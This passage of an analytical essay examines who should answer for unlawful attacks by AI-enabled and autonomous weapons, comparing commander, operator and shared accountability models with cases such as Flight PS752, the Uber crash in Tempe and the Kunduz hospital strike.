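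- **Accountability.** The unit reports and investigates every unintended attack, and the findings go to everyone who designs, teaches or uses the weapon, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

This is more useful to a commander than the word "appropriate". But Deveraux also wants policy to treat the requirement for appropriate human judgement as met when a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack. That could reward paperwork, because a tired staff can complete a checklist without taking in what it shows, as some of the Berlin students did with their readings. Investigators should ask what the staff assumed about the target area and whether anyone checked that it was still true at launch.

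Deveraux also says that a human is always "in the loop", because people design the weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to use it. He would redefine the loop so that no weapon could ever fall outside human control. His definition makes clear that people must answer for the weapon, but it doesn't help anyone stop a missile already flying towards the wrong aircraft.

### What the model asks of operators

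Under the commander model, operators answer mainly to their commander, through military discipline. If a trained operator leaves his console without permission, or ignores an order to turn off automatic mode, the commander can punish him, and the commander's superiors will expect it. An operator can also be criminally liable for his own acts, whatever his commander did.

Training operators is one of the commander's duties. Miller argues that "meaningful human control" should mean whatever control a responsible commander needs. His first requirement is that commanders can understand a weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces. If an operator misses a fault that nobody taught him to recognise, the first question is why his commander let him run the system. The model therefore gives commanders a reason to train operators, even though it blames commanders for accidents.

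The shootdown by the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024 shows how the commander model would work. Under that model, it was mainly the captain's failure that the sailors on watch didn't know about the IFF outage, because he was responsible for how one watch handed over to the next. His superiors should answer for how little time the ship spent with the carrier group, because he did not decide that.

The same applies to courses. A battery commander can't lengthen the Army's course for Patriot operators, and he has to work with the soldiers who come out of it. He can give them extra practice, or tell his superiors that they are not ready and refuse to use automatic mode until they are. If his superiors overrule him, they should answer for the crew's lack of training. If he says nothing and certifies the crew, he shares the fault.

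Discipline can also work against learning. West wants units to punish unlawful decisions in training promptly and routinely, so that soldiers know what to expect. Deveraux wants operators to report mishaps so that other units can learn from them. An operator who expects punishment for every wrong answer in the simulator is unlikely to report that he nearly shot down an airliner. Commanders could meet both aims by punishing operators who knowingly break a rule and giving more practice to those who make honest mistakes, provided that operators trust them to keep to that distinction.

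### When the system makes the mistake by itself

Suppose the battery is in automatic mode, within all of its commander's limits, and destroys an airliner because of a software fault that nobody could have foreseen. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime. A computer cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions, and the commander cannot punish it. Since the operators did nothing wrong either, the doctrine does not apply.

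West accepts that sometimes nobody is criminally liable. Following the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, she distinguishes a *malfunction*, an unforeseeable hardware failure, from an *error*, an unforeseeable software failure. Neither is a war crime without human fault, so she sees no gap in criminal accountability, although the state may still have to pay for the harm caused by an error. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) likewise argues that nobody should be criminally liable when no human acted intentionally or recklessly.

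It is hard to disagree with West about the commander who did everything right. But her own test is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable, and the answer is less reassuring than she suggests. She concedes that errors are more likely in weapons that use AI. Accountability may not change much if such a weapon replaces an artillery shell, but more is lost if it replaces a soldier at a checkpoint. A soldier who recklessly shoots a family can go to prison, and so perhaps can a commander who knew the soldier was dangerous and left him there. If a machine shoots the same family because of an unforeseeable error, neither conviction is possible.

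Defenders of the commander model can partly answer this objection by pointing to the commander's own conduct. If he sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that nobody has tested it among civilians, he may be reckless, and a court can convict him for that decision without finding a subordinate guilty.

Miller adds that commanders must investigate when a weapon does something unexpected, and wants designers to make such investigations possible. This matters most after the first mistake. If the battery fires at an airliner and the commander leaves it in automatic mode without finding out why, he can hardly claim he could not have foreseen a second attack.

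Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the doctrine of command responsibility will need to change as such weapons spread. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would adapt both the doctrine and the law on assisting a crime to cases in which AI produces the unlawful attack. One option is to treat the weapon as a subordinate and ask whether the commander knew, or should have known, what it was about to do. This would cover a commander who ignored a warning from the testers, but not a fault that nobody could have known about. It would also allow courts to convict some commanders of war crimes for carelessness alone.

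The military can hold careless commanders accountable without any change in criminal law. Superiors don't have to find a crime before removing a commander who prepared his battery badly. If he prepared it well, they should still require a full explanation, but dismissing him would only punish bad luck. Filler's point that leaders do not suffer for every failure suggests he would agree.

### Ninety seconds to approve a strike

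Commanders may also have to approve recommendations they have no time to check. In The Cove's 90-second scenario, a partner country's software recommends a strike on one of seven listed targets at 2.47 am. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the Australian commander has met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The software gives a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander's legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him.

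He asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's. He puts one question to the partner's intelligence officer, then approves the strike. It goes as planned, and he thinks about it for the next six months. The article says he was lucky that the procedure he made up on the spot was the right one.

The score gives him less information than it seems to. In Devitt's example, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how well the object fits the software's model, and an enemy can exploit this with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Even if each of the seven targets had a 0.94 chance of being correct, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that at least one was wrong, assuming the errors were independent.

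If this target turned out to be a family, command responsibility probably wouldn't apply, because the partner's analysts are not the commander's subordinates and may have made an honest mistake. A court could still examine the commander's own decision, but an officer who took legal advice and questioned the partner does not look reckless. His superiors could more easily hold him to account, though it isn't obvious that they should. *Responsible AI Symposium*, a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, calls it unrealistic to expect every commander to understand how AI systems work, and suggests that this may make the traditional standard unfair.

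Filler would answer that the important judgement should come earlier. Someone senior agreed that Australian officers would act on this software's recommendations, and had weeks to ask for its test results. Since command responsibility applies at every level, under the commander model that person can be held to account for accepting the software, and the officer on duty only for what he could do in ninety seconds. This division is fair, but it works only if investigators look beyond the officer who approved the strike.

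The Cove's remedy is for units to write their procedures in advance. Besides the read-aloud drill, it suggests that staff flag any recommendation from a model that was recently updated or trained on data of unknown origin. A second officer would have to approve the riskiest strikes, although pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment. The legal officer would ask five set questions, which in the scenario leaves six seconds for each. The most valuable is whether the unit could show that the target is lawful from information that does not depend on the AI, because if it could not, the commander would be relying entirely on the partner.

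The article also proposes that units review strikes that AI recommended, naming the model and recording what people checked. The reviews should include strikes that went well, because a good result can hide a bad procedure.

According to the article, the commander can also refuse. West holds that the law already forbids him to rely on a system unless he is confident that the attack will be lawful, and requires him to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Filler warns that refusing can also do harm if the alternative is a slower or less accurate method that kills more people. That would matter if the target were about to attack someone. Nothing in the scenario suggests that it was, so the commander could reasonably have let the ninety seconds run out.

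The commander's duty to seek information continues after the strike. If he approves a recommendation on Monday and by Friday still hasn't asked how often the partner's software is wrong, lack of time is no longer much of an excuse.

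## Accountability that rests on the operator

The *operator model* makes operators answer for their own acts and omissions in running a system, whatever their commander did. Even when a commander has set careful limits, usually only the operator can see the screen during an attack. If an operator sees that the battery's computer has mislabelled an airliner as a missile and lets the battery fire, it would be odd to blame only the officer who permitted automatic mode that morning.

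Soldiers already answer for what they do under orders. One of the Nuremberg principles, listed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016), is that a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility for a crime, provided that "a moral choice was in fact possible". A computer's recommendation carries less authority than a superior's order, so it can hardly excuse an operator who had such a choice.

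People also answer for doing nothing when it was their job to act. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown cannot defend himself by saying he didn't push her in. An operator supervising automatic mode is in the cabin to stop bad shots, so if he can stop one, he has a duty to. The proviso about moral choice also applies here, because he had no choice if the missile left before he could react.

### From intention to negligence

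To convict someone of a war crime over a death, prosecutors must prove both that the person caused it and that they had the *mental element*, meaning the knowledge, intention or recklessness that the crime requires. Justice in Conflict notes that the mental element is especially hard to prove when a weapon behaves unpredictably because it has learned something odd, misread a sensor or broken down.

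The table applies the different states of mind to an operator who could stop the battery from shooting at an airliner. The last two columns cover the main treaties that define war crimes of this kind, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Both columns largely follow Bo (2022), *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

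| State of mind | The operator in the cabin | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the missile to hit the airliner | Enough | Enough |
| Indirect intent | Does not want this, but is practically certain it will happen | Enough | Enough |
| Recklessness | Realises the track may be an airliner and lets the battery fire anyway | Enough, as lawyers have interpreted it | Not enough, though they disagree about some kinds of risk-taking |
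| Negligence | Never thinks of an airliner, though a careful operator would have | Not enough | Not enough |

Recklessness differs from negligence only in that the operator was aware of the risk, so the two can look identical from outside. An operator who wonders whether he is looking at an airliner and attacks anyway is in more legal danger than one who never wonders. Under command responsibility, a court can convict a commander for subordinates' crimes he should have known about, but it cannot apply that lower standard to the operator's own attack.

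Which standard applies depends on the state and the court. The United States, for example, has ratified neither treaty.

### When the operator only watched

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon is most likely to go wrong by failing to act. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, imagines a case in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks heads for a bus full of civilians and its operator fails to stop it.

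Definitions of war crimes fit this case badly because they describe actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. The rule of precautions also obliges people to suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful, but breaking it is not in itself a war crime under either treaty.

A prosecutor could try to argue *commission by omission*, which treats a failure to act as equivalent to an act when the person had a legal duty to act. Most national criminal laws allow this. Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a similar clause, and scholars disagree about whether the International Criminal Court can convict people for omissions without it.

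Even where the law allows the argument, the prosecutor has to show that the operator had a duty to stop the attack and was able to stop it. Bo thinks operators have this duty, because the duty to suspend an unlawful attack applies to the people who carry it out, but she admits that someone could distinguish monitoring an attack from carrying one out. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), she argues that the ability to supervise, intervene and stop an attack should be a precondition for guilt by omission, at least in some situations. She wants a new treaty obligation to guarantee that ability, since otherwise nobody would answer for some unlawful attacks.

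Another difficulty is that nobody aimed at the bus. An attack that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction is unlawful, but neither treaty defines a separate war crime that covers every such attack. International tribunals have instead treated indiscriminate attacks as the crime of attacking civilians. That crime fits someone who wanted to hit civilians better than an operator who risked hitting them.

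### Heller and Bo on honest mistakes

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that these weapons create an *accountability gap*, in which a weapon does what would normally be a war crime but no human is guilty of it. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) replies that human soldiers already create such gaps. If a soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance that he believes is an enemy tank, he has committed no war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Such mistakes are common in war, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

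For Heller, the objection succeeds only if autonomous weapons make more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do. But he argues that an operator who keeps using a weapon after learning that it has behaved unpredictably "could hardly plead ignorance" when it does so again. Sometimes another person has the guilty knowledge. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know that it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, though not the officer.

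Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She suspects that people use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the targeting process. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes a strike after which everyone can blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander pushed him into an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander thinks he acted on good information, and AI gives everyone one more thing to blame.

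Bo also rejects Heller's comparison between people and machines. Armed forces mostly use the two together, so it is often impossible to separate human error from machine error, and there are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. She expects the law's focus to shift from people who launch unlawful attacks to people who fail to stop them, and to what risks they could foresee. That would expose many more operators to prosecution, and she worries that courts will "misplace responsibility on operators". When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

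Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison but does not return to accountability. He says psychologists have studied human error well enough to show how soldiers are likely to fail in combat. He agrees with Bo that automation bias is a reasonable fear, but points out that it does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when the machine is right is algorithm aversion. He also doubts that training can do much for human soldiers, partly because instructors can't expose them to a realistic fear of death. The same limit would apply to training a Patriot crew for the moment it believes a missile is heading for its cabin.

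Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the number of attacks that cannot be punished or the share that can. Suppose soldiers make 100 wrongful attacks, of which 90 are honest mistakes and 10 are reckless, and the weapons that replace them make 50, all through unforeseeable errors. By Heller's measure this is an improvement, since the number of unpunishable attacks falls from 90 to 50. A critic could reply that courts used to be able to convict someone for one attack in ten and now cannot convict anyone.

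Heller's measure seems the better one, because sparing people's lives matters more than punishing someone for their deaths. But his argument depends on the weapons making fewer errors, which he acknowledges is a prediction. His claim about current law, that guilt depends on what the operator knew, is better supported. If the law shifts towards foreseeable risk, as Bo expects, the operator's knowledge would matter even more.

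### Dereliction of duty

An operator who has committed no war crime can still face a military court. In American law, the usual charge for carelessness on duty is *dereliction of duty*, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The statute's text, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 892*, covers anyone who "is derelict in the performance of his duties" and includes no test of what the person knew.

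That test comes from the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials. An older edition published by the Department of Defense requires the prosecutor to prove that the accused had certain duties, "knew or reasonably should have known" of them, and failed to perform them, either wilfully or through neglect or "culpable inefficiency". UCMJ Defense's *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, a law firm's guide that cites the 2024 edition, gives the same wording and lists an extra element for cases in which the neglect caused death or grievous injury.

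This threshold is much lower than the one for war crimes. Suppose the battery's procedures require the operator to compare every suspected missile with the list of civilian flights. He neglects to do this, it never occurs to him that the track might be an airliner, and the battery shoots the airliner down. He has probably committed no war crime, because he was negligent at most. But he knew he was supposed to check the list, so a court-martial could convict him of dereliction.

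The penalties are lower too. According to Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, another defence lawyer's guide, the maximum for negligent dereliction is three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for that time. If someone died, the maximum rises to 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

The words "should have known" refer to the duty, not to the fault in the software. To convict an operator, prosecutors must therefore show that he neglected a duty, such as checking the flight list. Showing that an expert would have spotted the fault is not enough. The Manual also exempts people who fail through ineptitude, such as a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still cannot shoot well enough to qualify. An operator who checked the list as best he could but misread it under pressure might have a similar defence.

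### How training changes what an operator can answer for

A passage posted on the military aviation forum Air Warriors, apparently from the Manual, says that regulations and "training or operating manuals" can show what an operator should have known about his duty, as can testimony from people who have held similar jobs. A prosecutor therefore doesn't need a witness who heard the operator say he knew his duty, and a record of what instructors taught him can become evidence against him.

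Suppose the battery's computer sometimes labels an airliner as an anti-radiation missile. An operator who has never heard of this fault lets the battery fire at an airliner. Another operator does the same with the same information on his screen, but a lesson on the fault had taught him to check a track's altitude and speed before accepting that label.

Monday's operator made an honest mistake. If nobody told him to check such tracks, and no manual or unit custom required it, it is hard to name a duty he neglected. The investigation should then turn to the people who knew about the fault. If testers reported it and the commander still let an untrained crew use automatic mode, he may have neglected his own duties.

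Tuesday's operator is in a worse position. The lesson taught him that he had to check, and he didn't, so a court-martial could find him derelict for a mistake that would otherwise have been excusable.

The training does not necessarily make what he did a war crime. The attendance record proves that he learned about the fault in March, but he was reckless only if he was aware of the risk on Tuesday night. A cabin recording in which he says "that could be an airliner" would be much stronger evidence. Even if he looked at the altitude, he may not have taken it in, like the Berlin students who looked at the correct readings and remembered them wrongly.

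The operator model therefore creates some bad incentives. Each lesson shifts some responsibility from superiors to the operator, so superiors may be tempted to run token lectures and operators to skip them. But under the "should have known" standard, an operator who skips a compulsory briefing is still responsible for what it covered. Most operators also care more about avoiding a mistake such as shooting down an airliner than about having an excuse for it.

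It is harder to stop superiors from blaming the operator for the failings of a poor course. Investigators could put other graduates of the same course in a simulator, show them the airliner among simulated missiles, and give them the same time to decide. Safety specialists call this a substitution test. If 17 out of 20 graduates also let the battery fire, the problem probably lies with the course or the display. If only two do, investigators have more reason to examine what the operator did that night.

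### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to the operator model is that it blames whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

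Her evidence comes partly from aviation. Bo quotes her finding that automated systems took over more control of flights while responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot". People relied on supposedly foolproof technology and blamed the nearest human when it failed. Bo also uses Jonathan Kwik's idea of a *forced error*, a real human error that earlier failures in the system made inevitable. If commanders give an operator thirty recommendations to approve in ten minutes, he will probably approve a wrong one, but it would be misleading to call this just his mistake.

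Weapons that process large amounts of data make the problem worse. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Boutin (2021) argues that the soldiers who fire such weapons may have little control over them. A soldier cannot meaningfully review a target that software chose in a split second from millions of data points. Boutin thinks commanders are better placed to judge a system because they can ask for its technical details and assess its reliability before using it.

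Saxon similarly argues that once a weapon acts too fast for people to supervise, proving the mental element of a crime may be impossible. He wants designers to address this by building weapons that work with their operators, so that operators still make real decisions and can fairly answer for them. He does not want courts to stretch criminal law to solve the problem, because its limits protect the accused from unfair punishment.

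*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* criticises the attention that people give to the almost mythical "human in the loop", and proposes asking whether a technology will make people in the organisation more or less answerable for harm. If a force keeps an operator in the cabin mainly to have someone to blame, its senior officers may answer for less than they did before.

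This is a strong objection to the way organisations often apply the operator model, but it does not refute the model. Blaming operators is unfair when they had little control, but some have plenty. An analyst who spends ten minutes studying a video of children playing, and then approves the strike because he wants to finish his shift, had enough control to be fairly blamed.

### When it is fair to blame an operator

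The Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law* summarizes Bo's proposal that it is fair to blame operators for failing to stop an attack if the law gives them a duty to stop it and makes sure they can. Besides a stop button, an operator needs to know what he is looking for and to have time to act, information that points to the error, and the authority to intervene. If he lacked any of these through no fault of his own, it is unfair to blame him for letting the attack go ahead.

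| What the operator needs | Where it mostly comes from | What training can add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of his duty and of how the system fails | Courses, manuals and briefings | Most of it, if somebody has found the fault |
| Time to notice, decide and act | The system's speed and mode, and how many systems he supervises | Faster recognition |
| Information that points to the error | Sensors, displays, data links and handovers between watches | The ability to interpret what is there |
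| Authority to intervene, and a control that works | Orders, rules and design | Practice in using them |

Training mainly supplies knowledge, and even that knowledge has limits. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), an earlier Opinio Juris post by Bo, warns that when an autonomous process comes between a person's action and its effects, the person is less able to foresee those effects.

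Training can sometimes make an operator fast enough to act in the time he has. Suppose he has eight seconds to stop a shot but needs twelve to recognise an airliner. Blaming him would be unfair, but if practice cuts the twelve seconds to five, it may be fair. If he has only two seconds to stop the shot, that practice makes no difference. The doubts raised in Congress about operators who supervise many systems also apply here.

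Missing information is harder to make up for through training. The sailors on watch in the Gettysburg, for example, did not know about the IFF outage. Exercises can help a junior operator speak up against a senior officer, but only the force can give him the authority to call a stop.

### Flight PS752 and the Uber crash in Tempe

An Iranian court has convicted air-defence personnel over the mistaken shooting down of an airliner, an error for which few have gone to prison. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had misaligned their radar by 107 degrees after moving the launcher, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. A message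 to the command centre did not get through, and the operator fired two missiles without the approval he needed. A Guard general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

In April 2023, Iran's judiciary announced that a military court had sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. The court held that the commander had fired against orders. Although he commanded the unit, he received the longest sentence mainly for his conduct as an operator.

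According to the official account, the operator was partly a victim of bad information. It may still have been fair to blame him, because he fired the missiles himself rather than failing to stop a computer from firing. The rule requiring approval existed for moments when he was unsure and could not reach his superiors. To obey it, he only had to hold fire, which he could have done in ten seconds and without knowing that the radar was misaligned. If the crew knew how to align the radar and neglected to, they were also at fault for some of the bad information.

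Holding him accountable was therefore reasonable, if the account is true. But the account does not explain why Iranian authorities left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an American attack. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that senior officials' decisions had led to the shootdown, and an association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham.

A civilian case followed a similar pattern. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a show had been streaming on her phone and that she had spent much of the trip looking down.

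The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had stopped putting a second person in each test car. The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

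A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Bo has noted a wider tendency to hold the users of self-driving vehicles responsible instead of the people who program them.

Vasquez knew her job was to watch the road, and she had brakes and permission to use them. The road was dark, but she probably had enough time and light to slow the car if she had been looking. So it was fair to hold her partly accountable. More training might have reminded her of a duty she already knew. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with planted failures might have kept her more alert, and Uber could also have kept the second person in the car.

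Neither case fits the idea of a crumple zone neatly, because Elish's image suggests an operator who could not have prevented the harm. Vasquez could probably have braked, and the Iranian officer could have held his fire. It still seems unfair that their convictions required so little of the people who had decided to disable the emergency brakes or keep the airspace open.

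## Accountability shared along the chain, and the objection that nobody answers

Under the *shared model*, designers, testers, commanders, operators and the state each answer for their own part in what a system does. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez would still answer for looking at her phone, and whoever at Uber switched off the emergency braking would answer for that.

The shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a tester hides a fault in the air-defence battery's software, and months later an operator who can see that the target is an airliner lets the battery fire. The operator had everything he needed to prevent the deaths, so the tester's dishonesty does not reduce the operator's responsibility, nor does the operator's failure excuse the tester.

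American policy already leans toward shared accountability. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Defense Department principle that its personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI capabilities". The principle covers the officials who order and test software as well as the crews who use it. It does not clearly cover a contractor's engineers, who are not department personnel but often make important choices, as RCA did when it left the climb indicator off the Aegis display.

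### Guiding, observing and terminating

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco sets out who decides what in a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. She thinks the debate about human control pays too much attention to the moment when somebody presses a button or fails to. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, her summary of the series for Just Security, describes control as a set of judgements that designers, commanders and operators make over a weapon's whole life. The series devotes an article to each group.

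The table applies this idea to the air-defence battery, and adds testers and the state to her three groups.

| Who | What they decide | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | What data to train the software on, and what the screen shows | Leaving airliners out of the data, or hiding the software's doubts from the crew |
| Testers | Which conditions to try, and whom to tell about the results | Passing the battery for conditions they never tried, or keeping quiet about a fault |
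| Commander | Mode, zone, hours and permitted targets | Allowing automatic mode under an airliner route |
| Operators | Which adjustments to authorise, and whether to stop a launch | Ignoring a warning they had time to act on |
| The state | Whether to field the battery, and how much to spend on tests and courses | Fielding it without the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires of its parties |

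Trabucco gives operators three tasks. They *guide* a system by authorising updates or adjustments that keep it in line with the commander's intentions and the law. They *observe* what it does in real time. They *terminate* an engagement when the system is about to break the law or go beyond its mission.

People rarely mention guiding when they discuss what operators can answer for. An operator who approves an update usually has time to think, whereas one who fails to stop a missile may have had two seconds. But he can't test the update himself. If his screen shows only that version 5 is ready to install, he has to trust the testers' work, and most of the blame for a bad version belongs to them. If it also shows that nobody has tried version 5 against low-flying aircraft, and there is an airfield two miles away, he knows enough to make a real decision.

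Trabucco acknowledges that fatigue, automation bias and poor displays limit how well operators can observe and terminate. In some ways, she writes, operators have the least control of anyone in the chain. She therefore wants armed forces to deal with these weaknesses earlier, in design and in the commander's planning. She argues that commanders must understand the risks of each system, but she does not expect them to write code, just as they do not now study the physics of bullets.

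Her subject is control, which is not enough to establish blame. An engineer who picked the best data available in 2024 has influenced every mistake the battery makes in 2026, but may have done nothing wrong. The shared model therefore needs a standard of conduct for each group. Commanders and operators already have orders, manuals and a military code, but a company's engineers may have little more than a contract, probably written with delivery dates in mind.

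### Deciding in advance who answers

Each of these roles also needs a named person. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), Australia has accountable officers for AI functions in defence, who document what they delegate. If the officer who answers for the battery's target recognition delegates the approval of updates to a major, and a document records this, investigators do not have to work out whose job it was.

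Computer logs alone can't settle who is accountable. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent existed and had permission to act, but not who was legally responsible for it or whether anyone had validly granted the authority. A log might show that the battery went into automatic mode at 2.14 am under a captain's login without showing whether the captain had the power to allow that. They propose registering every system to an identified person or organisation and having software check the legal limits on it each time it acts. They are promoting their own design, and they list defence use among its limits.

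If only one person is named, everyone else can stop worrying. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would designate one person for each engagement. That person can explain why he went ahead, but he can't usefully answer for data that an engineer chose three years earlier. It seems better to name the person responsible for each decision, such as approving the data, certifying the version in use, or allowing automatic mode that night.

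This takes more paperwork, and the record has to keep people's names after they change jobs. Officers often move every two or three years, while a missile system may serve for thirty. If the record lists only the current holder of each post, an officer who had never heard of a bad update approved in 2026 could be the one who answers for it in 2029. The major who approved it should answer for it, wherever he works by then.

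### Inquiries, reprimands and the Kunduz hospital

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues for *administrative accountability*, her term for the inquiries, sanctions and reforms that armed forces and governments can carry out without a criminal trial. An inquiry can examine carelessness that falls short of a war crime. It can deal with an organisation as well as a person, for example by reprimanding a colonel and rewriting the course that his crews took.

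The American response to an attack on a hospital shows what this can achieve, although people rather than software chose the target. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had reportedly seized.

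According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry, without a proper briefing or the list of sites they must not attack, and the link that should have sent them information in flight had failed. Their coordinates led to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match.

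In April 2016 US Central Command announced administrative or disciplinary action against 16 service members, including a general. The measures ranged from removal from command to letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, but included no criminal charges. The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

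The disciplinary action against 16 people after the Kunduz hospital strike went well beyond the response to the Vincennes shooting down Flight 655, when the Pentagon withdrew even a private letter of censure. It also fit what went wrong. A court looking for someone who intended to destroy a hospital would probably have found no one, but the inquiry could ask why the crew took off without the no-strike list, why the link failed, and why headquarters did not compare two sets of coordinates.

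But the military was investigating itself. It did not name the 16 people it disciplined, so the families could not find out who had answered for what. MSF, which had asked for an independent inquiry, called the penalties disproportionate to the deaths. A letter of reprimand can end an officer's career, but that is hard to explain to a bereaved parent.

Dickinson concedes that everything depends on whether officials are willing to pursue a case. She hopes that the people who run such procedures will come to believe in the rules and spread that belief through the service. Küsters and Conradie (2026) give less reason for optimism in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, where they list political resistance to accountability among the pressures that weaken human oversight of military AI, even when a human is formally in the loop. An inquiry into machine-learning software would probably also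 need records that the contractor may not want to hand over.

### How five people can be at fault and none of them guilty

Critics say that sharing responsibility spreads it so thinly that nobody can be held accountable. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, calls the result an "accountability void", because no single person understands or controls the system well enough to be legally culpable.

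This can happen with ordinary technology. Suppose the battery makes one wrongful attack in every 10,000 engagements when everyone does the job properly. Then five people each take a shortcut that doubles the risk. An engineer uses old data, a tester skips the night trials, a technician puts off a radar repair, the commander draws the zone a little wide, and the operator does not ask for the latest flight list.

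Any one of these shortcuts would raise the risk to two in 10,000, and each person could honestly tell an inquiry that they had accepted a small risk because they were short of time. Together the shortcuts raise it to 32 in 10,000, or about one in 300. Over 1,000 engagements, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.1 to about three. All five people were at fault, though not by enough for a conviction. West may be right that a death without human fault leaves no gap in criminal law, but that claim doesn't cover this case.

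The best reply is that a sixth person should have had the job of adding up the risks. If nobody had that job, the officials who set up the programme are at fault for not creating it. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for the whole as well as for the parts, but it is less useful to a prosecutor, since those officials were even further from the attack and would be harder to convict.

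Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that civil courts would not make up for this. American law protects the armed forces and their contractors from most such lawsuits, and few victims of a distant war could afford to sue or prove that a design was defective.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a more basic objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thinks a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates for that responsibility when a machine chooses its own targets. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it would sometimes choose badly, and the more freely it chooses, the less responsible they are for its choices. The officer who sent it into battle could not control which targets it picked, so blaming him would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes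 that using such a weapon is unethical because nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

Sparrow had in mind machines much more independent than an air-defence battery, for which a person has chosen the zone, mode and permitted targets. He also asks whether any one candidate deserves the blame for a death, while under the shared model several people each answer for a smaller fault. He could reply that five small faults still leave a family with no one who answers for the killing.

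Whether sharing accountability along the chain is enough depends on what people want from accountability. If a train crashes because of a worn rail, a missed inspection and a tired signaller, most people accept that three employees each answer for their own failure and that nobody answers for murder. This is harder to accept in war, because somebody built and launched the weapon to kill. But Sparrow's requirement would also rule out much ordinary warfare, in which tired people with bad maps kill the wrong people and no one deserves the whole blame.

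### Weapons that keep learning

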